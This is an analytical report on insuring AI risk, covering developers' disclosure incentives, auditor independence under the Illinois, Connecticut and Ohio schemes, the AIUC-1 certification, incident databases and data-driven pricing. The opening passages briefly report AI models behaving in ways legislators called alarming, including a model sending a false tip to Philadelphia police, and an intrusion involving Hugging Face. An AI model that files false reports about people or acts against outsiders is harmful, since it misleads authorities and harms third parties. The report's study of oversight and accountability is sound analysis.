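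Other reactions were mainly about what the models did. In September three state legislators who had written AI safety laws asked developers to agree on a safety pact that third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes the statement, which calls the models' behaviour "alarming" and a "warning shot", and prompt disclosure would not have made that behaviour less alarming.

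The clearest reaction to a delay came from the Philadelphia police, who called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took more than two months to detect and report the false tip its model had sent them. The tip did little harm, so their complaint was largely about the delay. But the police had not chosen to deal with Anthropic and could not take their business elsewhere. None of these cases shows a customer relying on AI less because a developer disclosed something late.

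### Why a candid developer can look worse than a silent one

Suppose two developers each have four similar incidents in a year. One searches its records and publishes all four. The other doesn't search, and the public hears only about the one that a victim reports. A buyer who counts known incidents would conclude that the candid developer is four times as dangerous. A careful buyer would ask how thoroughly each developer had searched, but in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, many people were not suspicious enough of silence.

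A developer deciding whether to disclose has to weigh this penalty against the risk that the incident comes out anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing an incident costs it $2 million in lost sales. Concealing it costs nothing if nobody finds out and $10 million if somebody does. Silence is then cheaper whenever the chance of discovery is below

$2 million / $10 million = 20%.

By this reasoning, a developer has the least incentive to disclose when the victim hasn't noticed anything. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI could hardly expect its part to stay secret. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, yet Anthropic told them and then the public. It may have expected questions after OpenAI's announcement, valued a reputation for candour, or thought it owed the victims the truth, a motive that this reasoning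 leaves out.

The penalty also gives developers a reason not to search their old test records. The penalty should shrink as more developers search their records and publish what they find, because buyers would then learn how many incidents are normal.

### When less trust is better

A developer's disclosure can lower trust and still leave the buyer better off. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent handles 200,000 conversations a year, each costly error loses the retailer $3,000, and staff can catch every error for $1 per conversation. Checking every conversation pays if more than one in 3,000 contains a costly error. The retailer believes the rate is one in 10,000, so it doesn't check. If the developer reveals the true rate is one in 1,000, the retailer will trust the agent less and start checking. Checking costs $200,000 a year and prevents $600,000 of losses.

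Some businesses seem to trust AI too easily. Willis' *Leaders must move from caution to control* (2026) warns that many organisations trust answers that "are not always challenged". SAS's *‘An imperative, not a magic pill’*, an announcement of research on insurers, describes users who trust generative AI more than older kinds of AI but do not always invest in the governance that would justify that trust. Willis is an insurance broker and SAS sells AI software, so both may gain if companies worry about governance. Neither statement gives a figure. There are far fewer good surveys of how much business buyers trust AI than polls of the public.

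Researchers at Willis and Rutgers Business School assessed the trustworthiness of eight AI assistants, measuring accuracy, consistency, privacy, fairness, transparency and governance, according to Risk & Insurance. High accuracy did not guarantee good results on the other measures. None of the eight met the "adequate" threshold for data protection, and some recommendations changed when the researchers altered only a person's demographic details. A retailer that judged an assistant by accuracy alone could easily miss both problems.

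The study did not measure users' trust in these assistants, so it can't show whether users trusted them too much. It also gave higher governance scores to systems with formal policies and outside audits, but these safeguards may not mean that a product fails less often.

Too little trust is wasteful as well. If the retailer believed that one conversation in 1,000 contained a costly error when the true rate was one in 10,000, it would spend $200,000 a year on checks to prevent $60,000 of losses. The developer could save the retailer $140,000 a year by publishing the true rate, provided the retailer had reason to believe it.

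## Which remedies would let outsiders price the risk?

Insurers could price AI risk most accurately if they could see how much each client uses AI, what goes wrong and which model was responsible. Some car insurers already get data like this for automated driving. Most proposals from lawmakers and the AI industry are for audits and incident databases, which would give insurers less information than this but more than they have now. More information would not, however, stop thousands of clients from failing at the same time.

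| Remedy | Withheld knowledge | Shared uncertainty | Correlated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and certificates | Reveal some of it, if the auditor is strict | Reduce it a little, through new tests | No effect |
| Confidential database of near misses | Reveals what firms choose to report | Reduces it by pooling experience | Can show that failures share a cause |
| Compulsory early warning data | Reveals more, if somebody checks it | Reduces it by pooling experience | Can show that failures share a cause |
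| Direct access to usage data, logs and claims | Reveals most of it | Reduces it as records build up | Shows how many clients use each model |
| Government backstop | No effect | No effect | Pays for the largest losses |

### A certificate linked to insurance

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements, which range from protecting customers' data to limiting made-up answers. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that is certified under the standard.

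Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. A company finds and fixes gaps in its safeguards, then AIUC tests the working agent with thousands of simulated attempts to make it fail. An outside firm, such as Schellman or BSI, audits the company's policies and records. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the company says the results persuaded insurers to cover agents that its customers deploy.

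The number of tests means little without the number of failures. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. An agent that passed all 417 could still fail similar tests up to 0.7% of the time. An underwriter also couldn't apply that rate to a furniture retailer's 200,000 conversations a year, because few shoppers are trying to trick the agent. The certification report gives pass and fail rates for each category, so an underwriter should ask for the report as well as the certificate.

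The certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The vendor decides which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. A retailer could therefore rely on a certificate that leaves out the refund tool it plans to use.

ElevenLabs says companies building on its platform start with up to 75% of the certification requirements met. One of them, an Italian property website, certified its agent in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. Certification this quick helps small, careful firms prove themselves. But the remaining requirements probably cover much of what is specific to the deployer, such as its documents and permissions.

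### Illinois, Connecticut and Ohio

Three states have passed or are considering laws that would give outside audits a legal basis. The laws differ in what the auditor can see and what effect its findings have in court.

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor sees | Legal weight of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 (voluntary) | The vendor chooses the outside auditor; AIUC does the technical tests | The agent and records within the agreed scope | None set by law |
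| Illinois (compulsory for large developers from 2028) | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | None specified |
| Connecticut (voluntary pilot from October 2027) | Not specified; presumably the company seeking verification | Whatever the verifier's own rules require | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Ohio (voluntary; still a bill) | Not specified; presumably the company seeking verification | Whatever the verifier's own rules require, including newly found risks | A presumption against liability |

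Illinois's requirement for outside audits has no equivalent in New York or California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but CSIS says that New York requires them too. Under the Illinois act, as posted on the General Assembly's website, the auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies, and may require it to read sensitive documents on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

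Insurers would then have some independent evidence on whether developers keep their safety promises. They would learn little about invented returns policies, because the framework doesn't have to cover them.

Connecticut's scheme could produce more useful figures. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state to approve up to five "independent verification organizations". Each must specify the harms it aims to prevent, the level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure that risk. An insurer could use a measured failure rate. But the act refers only to verifying AI models, and much of the retailer's risk comes from the instructions and tools it adds to the model.

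The legal benefit is also narrow. A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage from a risk the verification covers. A lawsuit by a shopper who can't return a sofa probably wouldn't qualify. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that the company can't use the evidence if it was reckless, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, when there may be few injuries or lawsuits to learn from.

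The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers a much larger reward. If a verified product injures somebody or damages property, the court would presume that the company isn't liable. To overcome that presumption, the person harmed would need clear and convincing evidence that the company misbehaved, for example by hiding a new risk from the verifier, and that this caused the harm. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists committee hearings in March 2026, where Fathom, which first proposed licensed verifiers, spoke in favour. According to CSIS, the bill was still in committee in August.

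The presumption would reduce premiums even if verification did not make products safer. Suppose a product causes injuries that would normally cost its insurer $12,000 a year, and the presumption defeats three-quarters of the claims. The insurer would expect to pay $3,000 and the injured people would bear the other $9,000, so the low premium would be poor evidence that the product is safe.

Ohio's attorney general would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if a verified product caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent, although the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem. A verifier with 100 products, each with a 1% yearly chance of such a harm, would have a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. This risk would give verifiers a strong reason to be strict, but also a reason to refuse products used in medicine or transport, where buyers need verification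 most.

### Can a developer choose a lenient auditor?

In the earlier example of 100 AI vendors, safe vendors kept buying insurance as long as the test wrongly passed no more than 5 of the 50 risky ones. Even if every auditor is honest, nine or ten risky vendors will end up with a pass if those that fail can hide the result and try a second auditor who makes independent mistakes at the same rate. The safe vendors then stop buying insurance.

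According to CSIS, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil warns that developers will look for lenient verifiers, as banks looked for lenient credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the rating agencies were "supervised by no one", while the state would license verifiers. It adds that Connecticut and Ohio both bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they verify.

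This reply is weaker than it looks. American regulators formally recognised certain rating agencies from the 1970s and began to supervise them in 2007. Neither text bans verifiers from owning shares. Ohio's ban applies to members of a state advisory council, while the bill leaves the rules for verifiers to the attorney general. Connecticut asks applicants to describe their own policies on conflicts of interest.

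Illinois has firmer safeguards, although CSIS says the state sets no standards for auditors' independence. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year.

AIUC has a more unusual conflict, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders argue that this arrangement keeps AIUC honest, since it would suffer if certified agents caused losses. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, reports that a partner insurer would pay the claims while AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on losses. If so, AIUC has much less at stake. For example, at an invented commission rate of 15%, AIUC would earn $2,700 on an $18,000 premium, while its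 partner would bear a $1 million claim. AIUC would still lose future business if its certificates proved worthless.

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, in which some factories instead got an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

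The effect might be smaller for AI, because an AI model's behaviour is harder to re-measure than a factory's smoke. But a state could assign auditors and collect their fees in the same way, and could also require companies to disclose every failed attempt at certification. An insurer that expects to pay the claims could choose and pay the auditor itself, which would remove most of the auditor's incentive to be lenient.

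### A confidential database of near misses

An audit covers one company at a time. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, the US standards agency, to find out how AI fails across thousands of companies. CSIS supports the idea and calls it the cheapest of its four recommendations.

Their model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year, many about mistakes that nobody else noticed. The regulator had tried to run a scheme itself the year before, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names from the reports. Pilots are also safer reporting a mistake than keeping quiet, because the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation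 if they report it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

NIST would find it hard to offer AI companies the same bargain. A retailer whose AI agent has misled customers is probably more worried about lawsuits than fines. Even if NIST removes the retailer's name from a published report, a court could still order the retailer to hand over its own copy. CSIS says the voluntary database needs no new law, yet also promises companies a "safe harbor". NIST has no penalties to waive, so a useful safe harbour would probably need legislation. CSIS does want a law for a second, compulsory database of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

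CSIS expects actuaries to use the voluntary reports to estimate how often AI fails in each industry. But the aviation database carries a warning against this kind of calculation, because nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report. An AI database would have the same problem, and actuaries would also need to know how much each industry uses AI. The reports would be more useful for finding out what goes wrong and in what order, so that insurers know which safeguards to ask about.

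If NIST anonymised the retailer but kept the exact model version, an insurer could see that ten odd refunds at ten retailers had the same source. Removing the model's name to protect the developer would hide that pattern. CSIS argues that companies can share details of AI failures more safely than details of computer security weaknesses, since a false medical code gives attackers nothing to use. This is true of most wrong answers, but attackers could use the details of a jailbreak.

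Insurers could also pool their own records, which show what failures cost. Trout and colleagues recommend this and cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on past malpractice claims. The files showed that better monitoring of patients' breathing could have prevented many of the injuries. The profession adopted new standards, deaths fell sharply and insurance became easier to get. Other medical advances contributed, but the project suggests that pooled claims can be useful even if they don't capture every failure.

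### What carmakers' early warnings achieved

The United States has also tried making companies report early warnings. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tyre failures on Ford Explorers had killed many people. Under it, carmakers must send the road safety agency, NHTSA, regular figures on deaths, injuries, property damage, customer complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field. They also report how many vehicles of each model they produce, so the agency can calculate rates.

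An AI version would be much broader than California's duty to report catastrophes. Each quarter, a developer might have to report how many complaints about false answers it received for each model, along with the number of conversations. An underwriter could use those figures directly.

The results for cars have been mixed. NHTSA has used the data in its investigations, but it missed a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and that was eventually linked to more than 110 deaths. *Inadequate Data and Processes Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that NHTSA did little to check whether carmakers' reports were complete or accurate. Carmakers also had so much freedom in choosing categories that they could file reports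 on the same defect under different ones. NHTSA staff had a state trooper's report from 2007 that suggested a link between the switch and the airbags, but they overlooked it.

Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years and agreed in 2015 to pay $70 million in penalties.

OpenAI's staff likewise had signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in but did not connect them. Reporting such signs to an agency would help only if its staff could interpret them. AI failures are also harder to classify than failures of car parts. One company might record an invented refund as a false answer, and another as a customer-service complaint.

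Insurers would gain less than the agency. NHTSA publishes the figures on deaths, injuries and property damage, but it keeps warranty claims, field reports and customer complaints confidential, and these are often the earliest warnings.

### Driverless cars show what insurers can do with good data

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gave the reinsurer Swiss Re its mileage and insurance claims. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Swiss Re's benchmark for human drivers drew on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, and the researchers adjusted it for where Waymo's cars drive.

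| Liability claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

There were only two injury claims, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, and injury claims can arrive long after a crash. Even so, an insurer could be fairly confident that these cars cause fewer claims than human drivers do, and few other AI products have evidence nearly as good.

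The American insurer Lemonade uses such data to set prices. In January 2026 it launched a policy in Arizona that charges Tesla owners about half the usual rate for each mile driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which still requires a person to supervise. Tesla gave Lemonade data from its cars that shows when the software is driving.

The discount is weaker evidence of safety than the Waymo study. Lemonade may have chosen a round number to attract customers. Drivers may also use the software mostly on easy roads and take over when something looks dangerous. If a crash follows seconds later, the insurer has to decide whether that mile counts as the driver's or the software's. But Lemonade can correct the price as claims come in, because it knows the number of crashes and miles.

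Driving suits this approach unusually well. Every mile is a similar unit of exposure, and a century of human driving provides a comparison. People usually notice crashes and seek compensation, so most serious failures lead to claims. Waymo both develops and deploys its system, so the relevant information isn't split between a developer and a separate buyer.

Office software has few of these advantages. One conversation may be about a cushion and the next about a legal deadline. Firms rarely measure how often their human staff give wrong answers, and customers who get one may never find out. The retailer's agent is among the easier cases, because its conversations are fairly similar and it keeps a record of its refunds. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers partner with model providers to track how much each client uses AI. The retailer's $18,000 premium for 200,000 conversations works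 out to 9 cents each, so an insurer could charge per conversation and collect more when the agent handles more of them.

### Pricing from tests and activity logs

An insurer can use test results to set a starting price before an agent has any history, but tests of a practical size miss rare errors, so the insurer also needs to see what the agent does in ordinary use.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing from the agent's activity log, the record of every message it sends and every tool it uses. Their software scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly the agent caused the result. An action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores close to zero. The software then combines these scores with the customer's assets and the terms of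 the policy. In simplified form,

expected payout = chance of a claim × share caused by the agent × share the insurer pays × average loss between the deductible and the limit.

Suppose a refund task has a 0.1% chance of a claim, the agent is 80% responsible, the insurer pays 80%, and the average loss above the deductible is $5,000. The expected payout is then 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $3.20. The premium is this amount plus a loading, part of which depends on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

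In a simulation, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. A flat price had overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. But the simulation used much the same rules to generate losses as to set prices, so we would expect a close fit. The results were weaker in a test on 5,000 real logs from coding agents. Given a riskier and a safer run, the score ranked them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

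The logs may be more useful for preventing losses than for pricing them. In a separate test on 1,000 real coding logs, Xu and colleagues used the score to decide when a person should review an action before the agent took it. This cut the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%.

The method also needs an agent with a narrow job. An insurer can compare thousands of refund tasks, but a general assistant that writes code and negotiates leases produces few comparable records. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that the number of records an insurer needs grows with the number of features it has to track, and limits on an agent's permissions keep that number down.

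Even perfect logs would not remove correlated loss. Let q be the yearly chance of a shared model failure, S the average claim per client if it happens and N the average claim if it doesn't. As the number of clients grows, the variance of the insurer's average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(S − N)².

For the insurer whose 1,000 retailers all rent one model, q is 1%, S is $1 million and N is zero. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about $99,500 per policy, or about ten times the expected loss of $10,000. Signing up another 9,000 retailers on the same model would not reduce this standard deviation.

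### Would better prices make AI safer?

The experience of cyber insurance suggests that accurate prices may not make firms much more careful. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), argue that cyber insurers learned to price and spread the risk of attacks without doing much to improve their clients' security. They attribute this partly to a lack of reliable data on which safeguards work, and want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form.

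The data is missing partly because lawyers often take charge after a breach. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, because a claimant might obtain the report. The insurer could then pay for an investigation and learn very little from it. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurers avoid this by requiring a structured technical report before they settle a major claim.

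CSIS says in its summary that cyber insurance never developed the checks that would have let insurers control risk, but says in a later section that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like. Both claims are partly true. Many insurers began to require basic protections, such as a second login step, after ransomware losses rose around 2020, some twenty years after the first cyber policies.

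*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains more generally that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and discounts more than make up for moral hazard. That is most likely when firms were taking too little care to begin with. A vendor with $2 million in assets, for example, has little financial reason to worry about the difference between a $5 million claim and a $50 million one.

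Trout expects insurers to achieve least with small risks and product faults, because customers already punish a vendor whose product fails. By this reasoning, insuring the retailer's agent would mostly spread its losses. Insurers could do more about catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, who cannot punish the vendor by taking their business elsewhere. The Hugging Face break-in also harmed an outsider, though on a much smaller scale.

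Trout doubts that insurers will do this by default and proposes a law that would make the few leading developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. The law would forbid a developer to rely on an insurer that it alone owns. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to inspect the others. Competing developers might be reluctant to open their records, but a jointly owned insurer could at least insist on seeing them.

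From 2020, Lloyd's of London phased in a rule that every policy must state whether it covers cyber losses, and CSIS wants American regulators to require the same for AI. An insurer that has to promise cover explicitly has more reason to charge for it, and a retailer that sees an exclusion in writing can look for another policy. The rule would not give insurers new information about how AI fails, however, and CSIS accepts that some would respond by excluding AI.

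### A backstop pays for losses but does not explain them

With a government backstop, the state promises to pay for losses above a certain size. This directly addresses correlated loss, because private insurers no longer need enough capital for a year in which everybody claims at once. But a backstop provides no information about how likely such a year is, and it gives insurers less reason to find out because they have less to lose.

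A government backstop can preserve some of that incentive by making the industry pay for losses before taxpayers do. CSIS favours the American system for nuclear accidents, in which each operator buys private insurance, all operators share the next layer of losses, and the government backstops losses beyond those two layers. Trout and colleagues sketch a version for AI with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

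The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe before one happens. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.
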